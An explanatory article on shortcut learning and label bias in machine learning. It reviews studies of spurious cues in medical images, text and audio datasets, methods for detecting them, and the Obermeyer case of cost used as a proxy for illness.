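DeGrave, Janizek and Lee recreated this arrangement in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* by combining 408 positive images, gathered from scientific publications and websites, with 112,120 negative images from NIH. They also built a dataset that looked safer, with positive and negative images both from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on either dataset had AUCs above 0.99 on held-out images from the same dataset, but only 0.70 to 0.76 on images from the other. The researchers describe this as losing half the predictive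 performance, which makes sense if performance is measured from 0.5, the AUC for guessing.

The researchers tested several other possible causes of the drop. Simpler networks showed the same gap, as did networks trained with stricter labels, which counted an image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it. The stricter labels made it less likely that the two datasets simply posed different tasks.

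To find out what the networks were using, the researchers made saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affected the prediction. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the left–right markers, the edges of the image and the diaphragm. The researchers then swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. The network's estimate for the negative image rose from about one in a million to about 50%, while its estimate for the positive image fell only from nearly 100% to about 99%. Of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, almost none had as large an effect. These figures come from a single pair of images, so they don't measure the average effect of a marker.

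The external test probably overstated the networks' performance too. In both datasets, the shoulders sat higher in the frame in positive images than in negative ones, and moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners raised the estimated odds of COVID-19 several hundredfold. Because the datasets shared this pattern, a network that relied on it could still do well on the external test. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that genuine signs of disease accounted for only a minority of the networks' performance.

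There is little evidence that patients were harmed. DeGrave told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that clinical use of these models was probably "rare or nonexistent", since hospitals normally diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test. At least one model, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals, but it is unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research.

### Beer and refried beans

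If a network predicts something that an X-ray should not show, a shortcut is the obvious explanation. Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling applied this idea by training networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. The X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American research project. The AUC was 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans, both clearly better than guessing. ZME Science reports that even after extensive preprocessing of the images, the networks still found patterns invisible to people.

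According to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, the networks relied on patterns such as differences in X-ray equipment and markers of the clinical site. They could also learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken. Attempts to remove these influences had little success, because a network prevented from using one pattern would use another it had previously ignored. The study also produced saliency maps for the beans prediction, which *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* calls spurious. When such a map highlights part of a knee, that is not evidence that the knee itself contains information about whether the patient eats beans.

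These predictions are possible because diet and drinking vary with region, age and sex, and an X-ray can carry information about all three. A network that recognises the clinic can therefore do better than chance without detecting any effect of beer on the knee. A researcher who asked a more plausible question, such as whether knee X-rays predict heart disease, might get a similar score for similar reasons and wrongly report a discovery.

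### Cameras and scanners in 2026

The problem persists in newer models. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) looked for it in general-purpose vision models, which developers train on huge image collections and then reuse for many tasks. Each picture carries faint traces of the camera and of later processing, such as the amount of JPEG compression. These traces correlate with what the picture shows. In a large collection of captioned web images, for example, football pictures tended to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land.

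The researchers tested the cause by strengthening the link between compression and class. They saved the pictures in ImageNet with 22 different compression settings and gave each class its own setting. In some versions every picture had its class's setting, and in others only some did. The more pictures had their class's setting, the worse the trained network did on the original test pictures and the better it did on test pictures compressed in the same way as the training set. It also became better at recognising traces they had not manipulated, such as those left by resizing and the make of camera.

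The effect is real but small in the unaltered collection. A standard network trained on ordinary ImageNet held enough information about a picture to identify its compression level, out of six, 37% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. To test whether this information affected recognition, the researchers labelled each test picture by finding the training pictures that the network represented most similarly. They compared accuracy when the training pictures of the right class shared the test picture's compression with accuracy when those of the wrong classes did. The difference was 2.7 percentage points, and 4.2 points when they varied resizing instead. The network therefore depends mostly on other features, though a few points could matter in a task where the camera is strongly correlated with the label.

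In medicine, *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* (Bender, Knopp and colleagues, 2026) shows that scanners of the same model leave distinguishable traces in their images. Photoacoustic imaging sends laser pulses into the body and records the sound waves that tissue emits as it absorbs the light. Four scanners of one model differed in their noise, laser energy and faulty sensors. Even after the researchers corrected the images for known faults, a network could tell two of the scanners apart perfectly. When it used all the laser wavelengths, it had an AUC of 0.98 on a patch of three by three millimetres, about 1% of the image.

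They then trained networks to detect peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries in the legs, and varied how closely the disease was linked to the scanner used, from 0 (no link) to 1 (a complete link). Bias was already visible at 0.25, and at 1 the networks' answers depended entirely on the scanner. Training tends to favour a shortcut when, as here, the scanner is easy to identify and the disease is fairly hard to detect (an AUC of about 0.77).

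When illness and scanner were unrelated in the training data, the networks worked about equally well on both machines, even though their internal values still contained information about the scanner. A trace that a network can detect harms its predictions only if the training data make the trace useful. The two scanners in the disease experiments were different versions of the same model, so identical machines might be harder to distinguish.

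### Annotators' habits in text

People who write examples for a dataset also leave patterns in it. In a task called natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. To build a large collection of such pairs, researchers showed paid workers photo captions and asked them to write, for each one, a sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false.

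In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) gave a simple classifier only the second sentence of each pair. The classifier could not check whether that sentence followed from or contradicted the first, yet it was right 67% of the time, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. The workers who wrote the sentences had used the same tricks repeatedly. To write a false sentence, they often added a word such as "nobody" or "no". To write a true one, they made the caption more general, for instance by replacing "man" with "person". More advanced models that read both sentences were about 86% accurate overall but only about 71% accurate on the pairs that the simple classifier got wrong.

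*Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) reported a more complete collapse in performance. Each question in the test gave a claim, a reason for it and two possible assumptions, only one of which made the reason support the claim. BERT, a leading language model at the time, scored 77%, three points below people without training in the task. But it still scored 71% when given only the two assumptions, without the claim or the reason. Words such as "not" were more common in the correct assumption. The researchers then added a second version of every question, with the claim negated so that the other assumption became correct. Each cue word now appeared equally often in right and wrong answers, and BERT's best score fell to 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

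Later language models changed this in two ways. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) found in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* that more extensive pre-training made models better at learning from the few examples in which a cue is misleading, but helped much less when there were no such examples. Modern chatbots also usually answer from written instructions, without special training on thousands of labelled pairs from one group of workers, so they have less opportunity to learn that group's habits. Fine-tuning a model on such a collection restores that opportunity.

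Annotators now also influence chatbots, which developers commonly train on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. Those judgements have patterns of their own. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found that much of the apparent improvement from this kind of training came from longer answers. These are often fuller, but a model can increase length without adding anything useful.

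### When the source goes with race or gender

These traces can produce unequal errors when groups of people attend different hospitals, even though none of the traces is about race or gender. At the rates in the pneumonia study, the odds of a pneumonia label were about 43 times higher at Mount Sinai than at NIH. Suppose a patient at each hospital has the same signs in the lungs, and those signs multiply the odds of pneumonia by ten. A model that combined the signs with each hospital's rate would estimate a probability of 84% for the Mount Sinai patient and 11% for the NIH patient.

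If most Black patients attended a hospital with a high recorded rate of the illness and most white patients attended one with a low rate, the model would give more false alarms for healthy Black patients and miss more white patients who were ill. If the rates were reversed, the errors would be too. The model could make these errors without any information about race, so removing race from the records would not prevent them. Part of the difference in error rates may be justified if the illness rates really differ, but not if one hospital merely labels doubtful cases as ill more often. Differences in how staff take images could have the same effect within one hospital, for example if they used portable machines more often for one racial group.

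A model can also use a patient's group, rather than the hospital, as a shortcut. *RoentMod*, a 2026 paper on chest X-rays, notes that models can accurately estimate age, sex and body size from images, and that this biases predictions when an illness is more common in one group. Knopp, Bender and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models*, using photoacoustic images of the calf from 147 people. A network predicted a person's sex with an AUC of 0.75, but because the sample was small, the 95% confidence interval was wide (0.52 to 0.94).

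They then trained networks to detect peripheral artery disease, keeping the numbers of men and women equal and the numbers of ill and healthy people equal, but varying how the illness was divided between the sexes. In the most extreme dataset, all the ill people were men and all the healthy people were women. Networks trained on it had an AUC 0.21 lower on a balanced test than on a test with the same imbalance. More unequal training data also generally led to more underdiagnosis of women relative to men. A model can therefore learn to use sex as a sign of disease even from a dataset that is half female and half ill. To notice this, developers have to count the ill and healthy people within each sex, hospital and scanner.

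## How hidden patterns are found

Counting the cases within each sex, hospital and scanner shows which shortcuts a dataset makes possible. It doesn't show which ones a model has learned, and it works only for attributes that someone thought to count. Other methods can partly address these limits, but most require running the model on new or altered inputs, or reading its internal values.

### Checking the data before training

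Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) automated the counting in a tool called G-AUDIT. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works, and npj Digital Medicine has published the results, according to ICT&Health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026). The tool takes a labelled dataset and any recorded attributes, such as a patient's age or the year of a photograph, and gives each attribute two scores.

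The first score, utility, measures how much knowing the attribute A reduces uncertainty about the label Y:

utility = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

Here H is entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. In the boat and truck example, the label starts with one bit of uncertainty. Knowing the background removes 0.71 bits, and knowing the shape removes 0.39 bits. G-AUDIT also adjusts the score for matches that would occur by chance.

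The second score, detectability, measures how well a network can read the attribute from the input. The tool trains a separate network to predict the attribute and checks its predictions on held-out examples. If the attribute is correlated with a disease that affects how the image looks, this network might guess the attribute by recognising the disease, so the tool trains separate networks on ill and healthy cases. An attribute is a likely shortcut only if both scores are high, because a model must be able to detect the attribute and gain from using it.

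Drenkow and colleagues applied the tool to a public collection of 25,331 skin images, where the task was to tell malignant lesions from benign ones.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

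The original height and width of the images scored high even though the researchers had resized every image to the same size. Original size is probably a proxy for the camera or the clinic. ICT&Health describes a skin cancer dataset from two clinics that used different cameras and had very different rates of cancer.

Before any adjustment, a two-valued attribute would have a utility of about 0.05 if it matched an evenly split label 63% of the time. To measure how much harm such a link could do, the researchers added an artificial mark to the images, varied how often it matched the label and trained a network each time. They then tested the networks on images where the mark always indicated the wrong answer. When the mark's utility equalled that of the top three attributes, the AUC was about 0.2 lower on these images. This is a worst case, because a clinic's camera is unlikely to indicate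 the wrong diagnosis every time.

Skin colour has a utility of zero in this dataset, so it doesn't directly help a network predict cancer. The network could still be less accurate on dark skin if the dataset contains few examples of it. Low scores for race and sex can also be misleading when another attribute is correlated with them. In medical notes that the researchers checked for stigmatising language, clinical specialty had a higher utility than race or sex in two of three tasks. But all the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were female, and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black. A model that relied on specialty could therefore still treat patients differently by race or sex.

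Drenkow and colleagues suggest that their tool would have automatically found shortcuts such as chest drains, which researchers discovered by looking through images. But it could have found the drains only if someone had recorded which images contained them. Genuine signs of disease can also score high on both of the tool's measures, so an expert has to decide which attributes are suspicious. The tool examines a dataset before any model exists, so it can only show which shortcuts a model could use.

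### Testing on a new source

The most direct check on a trained model is to test it on labelled data from a different source. Ribeiro and colleagues (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, did this with a classifier that sorted online forum posts as about Christianity or atheism. It correctly classified 94.0% of held-out posts from the same forums but only 57.3% of pages from religious and atheist websites. They also trained a second version after removing many words that they did not expect to be useful elsewhere. It scored lower on the forum posts (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%), so a developer who compared the two only on forum posts would have chosen the one that did worse on the web pages.

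A drop in performance on a new dataset does not show what caused it. Web pages differ from forum posts in many ways, and some may be harder to classify. The second classifier helps identify the cause because both versions were tested on the same pages, and the one without the suspect words did better. *Systematic auditing is essential to debiasing machine learning in biology* describes a procedure of this kind for programs that predict which proteins interact. Researchers first look for a drop on an independent dataset, then change the training data or the model to test each suspected cause. Zech and colleagues did something similar when they varied the pneumonia rates in data from two hospitals.

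A model can also pass this test while using a shortcut if the new data contain the same pattern, as with shoulder position in the COVID-19 images. Average accuracy can hide differences between groups too. Lab Manager reports that researchers "debiased" medical image models with one hospital's data and then tested them at five others. Overall accuracy stayed high, but some models had large fairness gaps, which the researchers could see only by scoring patient groups separately.

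### Hiding or swapping part of the input

If researchers suspect that a model relies on a particular part of the input, they can remove that part, or move it to another example, and see how the model's output changes. DeGrave and colleagues did this with X-ray markers. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) did it with a small tag naming the source of a photograph. About a fifth of the horse pictures in PASCAL VOC 2007, the standard collection of 9,963 pictures they studied, had such a tag in a corner.

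Two models can learn different rules from the same pictures. Researchers compared a neural network with a classifier that used an older technique called Fisher vectors, and both scored well on held-out pictures. Cutting a tag out of horse pictures greatly weakened the older classifier's answer of "horse" but barely changed the neural network's. When the researchers pasted a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the older classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse".

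Altered pictures can be unlike anything in the training data, so a model may react to the alteration itself, such as a blank rectangle placed over a hospital marker. To help check for this, researchers can compare the result with similar changes elsewhere in the picture, as DeGrave and colleagues did with 1,000 random swaps. Hiding one part also reveals little when other parts carry the same information, as they did in the pneumonia X-rays.

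### Explaining a single prediction

Local explanations can help researchers who don't yet suspect a particular shortcut. They estimate how much each part of a single input contributed to the model's answer. For images, the result is often a saliency map.

Lapuschkin and colleagues used a method called layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts with the model's score for an answer, such as "horse", and passes this score backwards through the network. Each unit's share is divided among the units that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions:

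Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ

Here Rⱼ is the share assigned to unit j, and zᵢⱼ is the contribution of unit i to unit j. At the end, every pixel has a share, and the shares add up to the original score. In some horse pictures, the older classifier's map was brightest over the source tag, which led the researchers to suspect that the classifier was relying on the tag. The neural network's map was brightest over the horse and rider.

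This calculation requires access to the model's internals. LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, needs only the model's outputs. It divides a picture into patches, or a text into words, and makes thousands of copies with random parts missing. It runs the model on all of them and fits a simple weighted sum that predicts the model's outputs from the parts present, giving the most importance to the copies closest to the original. The explanation consists of the few parts with the largest weights.

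For the religion classifier, LIME picked out "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words from the headers of forum messages. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. In a separate test, machine-learning non-experts recruited online compared explanations from the two versions of the classifier and were good at choosing the one that did better on the web pages.

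### The husky and the wolf

Ribeiro and colleagues also ran the field's best-known test of whether explanations help people notice a shortcut. They made the classifier bad on purpose, but writers often mention the test alongside faults that researchers discovered in real models. Delzer and Bender's *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), for instance, lists it among examples of spurious correlations in popular datasets.

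"Why Should I Trust You?" describes a simple classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies, using features from an early layer of an existing image network. Its 20 training pictures were chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further pictures, it predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

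The participants were 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They saw ten pictures with the classifier's answers. It got eight right but mislabeled a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The researchers asked whether the students trusted the classifier to work in the real world, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then showed the students the same pictures with LIME explanations and repeated the questions.

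| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations probably helped a great deal, but the same students answered both times, and no comparison group looked at the pictures twice without explanations. A second look may therefore account for some of the change. The task also suited LIME, because snow fills whole patches of a picture and is easy to name. The result gives little reason to expect that people would notice a network's reliance on JPEG compression, and it doesn't show how often real classifiers confuse huskies with wolves.

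### How explanations can mislead

A saliency map shows which part of an image matters to a model, but usually not which property of that part. A bright area over the lungs could mean that a network uses signs of disease or the contrast of a particular scanner, which affects the whole image. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", which no list of image patches can explain because the tone covers the whole picture.

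An explanation can also be wrong about the model. LIME approximates a complicated model with a simple sum, which may fail if the model behaves irregularly even for very similar inputs. The researchers tested LIME on models simple enough for them to know which words mattered. It found more than 90% of those words on average, while a rival gradient-based method found far fewer. These results are encouraging, but the test models were much simpler than the ones people most want to explain.

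Explanations can be less faithful for some demographic groups than for others, and an average can hide the difference. Suppose the simple sums LIME uses to approximate a model match its answers in 95% of cases from a group that makes up nine-tenths of the data, but in only 75% of cases from a smaller group. The average is 93%, yet an auditor could understand how the model treats the majority and be misled about the minority, where shortcuts often do the most damage. Explanations may be especially unfaithful for a small group when a network has memorised its few examples from that group, because memorised exceptions make a model's behaviour irregular. Developers can check for this problem by measuring the fit for each group separately.

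### Grouping explanations across a dataset

Nobody can study a separate map for every picture in a large collection, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the maps into groups. It computes a map for each picture of a class, shrinks the maps to a common size and measures how similar they are. A clustering algorithm then groups similar maps. A large gap in the numbers it produces, called eigenvalues, indicates that some groups are clearly separate. A person looks at the groups and decides what the maps in each one have in common.

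SpRAy found four groups among the older classifier's horse pictures. The maps highlighted a horse and rider in one group, and wooden hurdles and other riding equipment in another. In the remaining two groups, one of upright pictures and one of wide pictures, the maps highlighted the source tag.

SpRAy also exposed a shortcut in the neural network, which had seemed sound in the tag test. The network accepted only square pictures, so the researchers had filled in the borders of the others. In aeroplane pictures this padding was mostly plain blue, and the network used it as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing the type of padding strongly affected its answers. The researchers had missed this when they earlier looked through maps from all 20 classes by hand. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) extended the method to larger collections by plotting an intermediate result of the clustering as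 points on a plane, where a person can look for separate clumps.

Clustering works best when a strategy is common and its maps look alike. Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy under harder conditions, with little data and a spurious feature that almost always matched the label. They report that it performed poorly with complex features and severe imbalance between groups. This is a serious weakness, because the few examples where the feature and label don't match are the ones that best separate a shortcut from the intended rule. SpRAy also depends on the quality of the maps, so it cannot find a pattern that they don't show.

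### Probes

A probe tests whether a model's internal values contain a given piece of information, such as a patient's sex. Researchers run the model on many examples, keep its internal values fixed and train a small model to predict the attribute from those values. If the small model does better than chance on held-out examples, the information is present.

A probe's success doesn't prove that the model uses the information. Drenkow and colleagues trained a network to recognise malignant lesions in skin images, then replaced its last layer with a probe. The probe predicted the patient's sex with an F1 score of 0.77, where 1 is perfect and guessing between two equally common answers gives about 0.5. Yet sex had a utility of only 0.003 in this dataset, so using it as a direct clue would barely have improved the network's answers. The network may have held this information because skin differs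 slightly between the sexes, or because its earlier training on everyday photographs had given it general features.

When a probe fails to find information in a model, that is only weak evidence that the information is absent, since a very simple probe may miss information stored in a complicated form. To find out whether a model uses the information a probe detects, researchers have to change or remove that information and see whether the model's answers change. They have done this for race in chest X-rays.

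Some related methods report shortcuts that do not exist. Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) put more than 20 detection methods, including several kinds of probe, into one software package, *ShortKit-ML*. They tested 12 of the methods on artificial internal values that contained either a shortcut of known strength or none. Three methods reported a shortcut every time there was none. One was demographic parity, which compares how often different groups receive a positive answer. When the researchers required at least seven of the 12 methods to agree, the false alarms disappeared.

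This agreement means less than it seems to, because only five of the 12 methods gave results that varied. Three always reported a shortcut, and four never did because they depend on aspects of training or prediction that the artificial data lacked. When the shortcut was weak, shifting the values of the two groups by 0.2 standard deviations, only five of the 12 methods reported it, so the rule of seven would have missed it.

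### Counterfactual tests

A counterfactual test runs a model twice on the same input, changing one detail between runs, such as a name or a patient's race. Both versions are meant to be realistic, unlike a picture with part of it covered. Since everything else stays the same, a consistent difference between the answers shows that the change caused it.

SmarterArticles' *Medical AI Passed the Audit* (2026) describes an example from emergency medicine. Researchers built 20 teams of language models and gave them pairs of case descriptions that were identical except that one added the word "Black" to "a 47-year-old male". In 57 of 60 runs, the teams rated the version with "Black" as more urgent. The other three runs showed no difference.

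This pair alone cannot show whether the word "Black" mattered or whether mentioning any race would have had the same effect. The right comparison is with the White, Hispanic and Asian versions the researchers also made. Changing a name raises a similar problem, because a name can suggest age and social class as well as race. In medical images, it is even harder to change one trait without changing others. The test also doesn't show whether a difference is unfair, which depends on what care the patients need.

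Counterfactual tests are especially useful for chatbots because a chatbot's written reasoning may omit the detail that changed its answer. For example, researchers give a model pairs of résumés that differ only in the name.

### Automated searches in text and sound

Most of these methods depend on a person to suggest or recognise a pattern. Two tools from 2026 use language models for part of this work. *UNMASK* looks for shortcuts in text classifiers. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, such as a negative word in the second sentence. It writes each pattern as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text. *UNMASK* then uses statistical tests to keep only the patterns that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the data.

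The tool then checks whether the classifier uses these patterns. It first takes examples that contain a pattern but for which the associated label is wrong, and checks whether the classifier gives them that label too often. Then a language model rewrites texts to remove the pattern while keeping the meaning, and a different language model checks the result. If removing the pattern reliably lowers the classifier's probability for the associated label, *UNMASK* counts the pattern as used.

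The tool selected ten patterns in a collection of sentence pairs for natural language inference. BERT used nine of them, while RoBERTa, a similar model with more extensive pre-training, used six. One pattern combined "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second. It made the odds of the associated label ten times higher, yet neither model relied on it, so a strong correlation in the data did not reliably show what these models had learned.

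Nobody has a complete list of the shortcuts that BERT uses, so these figures can't show what share of them the tool detects. A collection of online comments allows a partial check, because people have recorded which of eight identity groups each comment mentions. Without seeing these records, the tool found patterns for six of the groups but missed "male" and "female", so an audit that relied on it would have given no warning about comments that mention men or women. The tool still did much better than a simple search for single words that go with the toxic label, which returned only insults and none of the eight groups.

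As a control, the researchers applied the tool to film reviews, where words of praise and blame legitimately indicate the label. It tested 13 patterns and correctly reported none as a shortcut. Its main limitation is that it can find only patterns that can be expressed in a short piece of code, which excludes most differences of topic or style. The rewriting is also imperfect, since 6 of 100 rewritten texts checked lost their original label, and removing a pattern may change other things about a text. The tool often removes several patterns at once, so the measured effect is an upper limit for each of them.

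Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, built a similar tool for sound. It silences short stretches of a recording to find the moments that most affect the classifier's answer. Six audio-language models describe these moments, and another language model looks for descriptions that recur across 30 recordings of the same class. The tool reports a description if at least three of the six models support it.

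To test the tool, the researchers collected sets of recordings in which a target sound always came with another sound, such as applause with laughter. They trained a classifier on each set and tested it on recordings with and without the accompanying sound. Each score below is the average of the share of target recordings that the classifier recognised and the share of other recordings that it correctly rejected, so guessing would give about 0.5.

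| Target and accompanying sound | Score with accompanying sound | Score without it | Tool's description of accompanying sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | "Laughter" |
| Bird, wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | "Continuous Sound" |
| Car, male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | "Male Speech" |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | "Speaking" |
| Dog, clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | none |

The researchers counted a shortcut as learned if a classifier did significantly worse when the accompanying sound was missing. By that standard, the classifiers learned four of the five shortcuts. The tool clearly named three of them and described the fourth, wind, only as a continuous sound. It didn't mention the clock, which the dog classifier had not learned to use, and it raised no false alarms for five classifiers trained without the accompanying sounds.

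The wind shortcut may be weaker than the table suggests. A bird classifier trained without wind also did better on windy recordings (0.845) than on the others (0.762), so the windy ones may be easier. The evidence for the liquid classifier is much stronger, because a classifier trained without speech scored 0.829 on recordings both with and without speech. But the label "Speaking" doesn't show whether the liquid classifier responds to women's voices in particular or to any voice, so an auditor concerned about gender would also need to test it with male speakers.

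The tool's other descriptions also need checking by ear. For applause, it reported "Explosion", which was a mistake by the audio-language models, and "Beep", which probably came from music cut off abruptly. The researchers chose five sound pairs, which are too few to estimate how often the tool would miss a shortcut in ordinary recordings.

### Which method finds which pattern

| Method | What it requires | What it can find | What it can miss |
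|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset audit | Labels and recorded attributes | Attributes that predict the label and are easy to detect | Anything nobody recorded, and whether a model uses it |
| Test on a new source | Labelled data from elsewhere | Reliance on patterns that differ between sources, even unsuspected ones | Patterns that both sources share, and the cause of a drop |
| Hiding or swapping parts | A suspected part of the input | Reliance on tags, ink and other cues in one place | Patterns spread over the whole input or repeated in several parts |
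| Saliency map or local explanation | One input at a time | Visible cues with a clear location | Colour, compression and other patterns without a location |
| Clustering explanations | Explanations for many inputs | Common strategies that people overlook | Rare or complex strategies, and anything the explanations miss |
| Probe | Internal values and a recorded attribute | Information that the model contains | Whether the model uses that information |
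| Counterfactual test | Realistic pairs that differ in one detail | The effect of a name, a stated race or a phrase | Details nobody thinks to change |
| Automated search | Many examples and capable language models | Unsuspected patterns that words or code can describe | Patterns that are hard to describe |

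## Labels that measure the wrong thing

The methods for finding shortcuts cannot show whether a label is a poor proxy, as the cost of care can be for illness. The same problem arises when a court judges who will commit a crime by using a score that predicts arrests.

Whether a label's errors follow a pattern matters more than how often they occur. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, call this kind of systematic error label bias. When a model uses medical bills to measure illness, clerks' occasional typing errors go in both directions and largely cancel out over many patients. But if one group receives less care for the same illness, its bills consistently understate how ill its members are, and a model trained on more of those bills only learns to reproduce the understatement more precisely. Past hiring decisions are a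 similarly flawed measure of merit if the recruiters were prejudiced.

### Bills as a measure of illness

Many American health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to help decide who should get them. By industry estimates, these tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one of the most widely used. Outside researchers can rarely examine a commercial algorithm in detail, but this team had its inputs, its predictions and the patients' later medical records.

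The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, to predict each patient's total medical costs the following year. It did not use race. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for enrolment in the programme, and asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

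| Patients with equal scores | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Cost in the following year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost in the following year, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic illnesses, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The algorithm was close to fair when judged by its own label, because Black and white patients with the same score went on to have about the same medical costs. But the Black patients were much sicker. They also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, so the difference was not just in how many diagnoses doctors had recorded.

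The two results are consistent because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year. The difference was $1,144 among patients with the same specific illnesses. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. An algorithm that predicted these costs correctly therefore had to underestimate Black patients' illness, and leaving race out of the inputs could not prevent that.

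All the patients had insurance, so lack of coverage does not explain the gap in spending. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty may contribute by making it harder to reach a clinic or take time off work, and that Black patients may also trust doctors less or receive different treatment from them. They cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to Black doctors accepted more preventive care than those assigned to white doctors. Their own data do not show how much each cause contributed.

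To estimate how many Black patients the programme was missing, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. With the cutoff at the 97th percentile, this raised the share of Black patients above it from 17.7% to 46.5%. The increase measures the disparity, but it doesn't show what a corrected algorithm would achieve, because the swap used the illnesses patients turned out to have, and that information isn't available when a model makes its predictions.

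In a more realistic test, the researchers trained three new models in the same way but on different labels, again without race. They then looked at the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest.

| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic illnesses | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
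| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from costs to illnesses nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group. However, that group accounted for less of the total spending, which matters if the programme's purpose is to save money. Avoidable costs are a reasonable compromise, because these programmes work mainly by preventing emergencies. Each of the three labels has a plausible justification, so a developer could easily choose one without realising how much the choice would affect who got help.

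Doctors did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If patients had been chosen at random from those with similar scores, 18.3% would have been Black, and chance could explain the difference. If doctors had instead chosen the patients with the most predicted illness at each level of risk, the share would have been 26.9%.

The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on about 3.7 million commercially insured patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients. When the manufacturer and the researchers changed the label to an index that combined health with cost, keeping the same inputs and training process, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. In 2019 they were still planning to include such improvements in a future version, so the reduction was measured only on past data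 and does not show that any patient's care had changed.

Other researchers have since used the case to look for a general remedy. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) reports that a racially balanced sample of 1,024 patients was enough for a tool called AEquity to identify the least biased of the three labels. A hospital could run such a check before training a full model, but it would still need to have recorded a better label, and many datasets contain only the convenient one.

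Replacing costs with diagnoses only partly solves the problem. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine*, a 2026 review, warns that recorded outcomes may reflect patients' access to care more than their burden of disease. A patient who rarely sees a doctor has fewer chances to be diagnosed. If Black patients at the hospital had more undiagnosed illness, a count of diagnoses would also understate their needs, though apparently by less than costs did.

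### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

An accurately recorded label can still mislead if treatment has already changed the outcome. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large American project from the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat low-risk ones at home.

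Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted features. But another system in the project, which learned rules that people could read, found that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and care there worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

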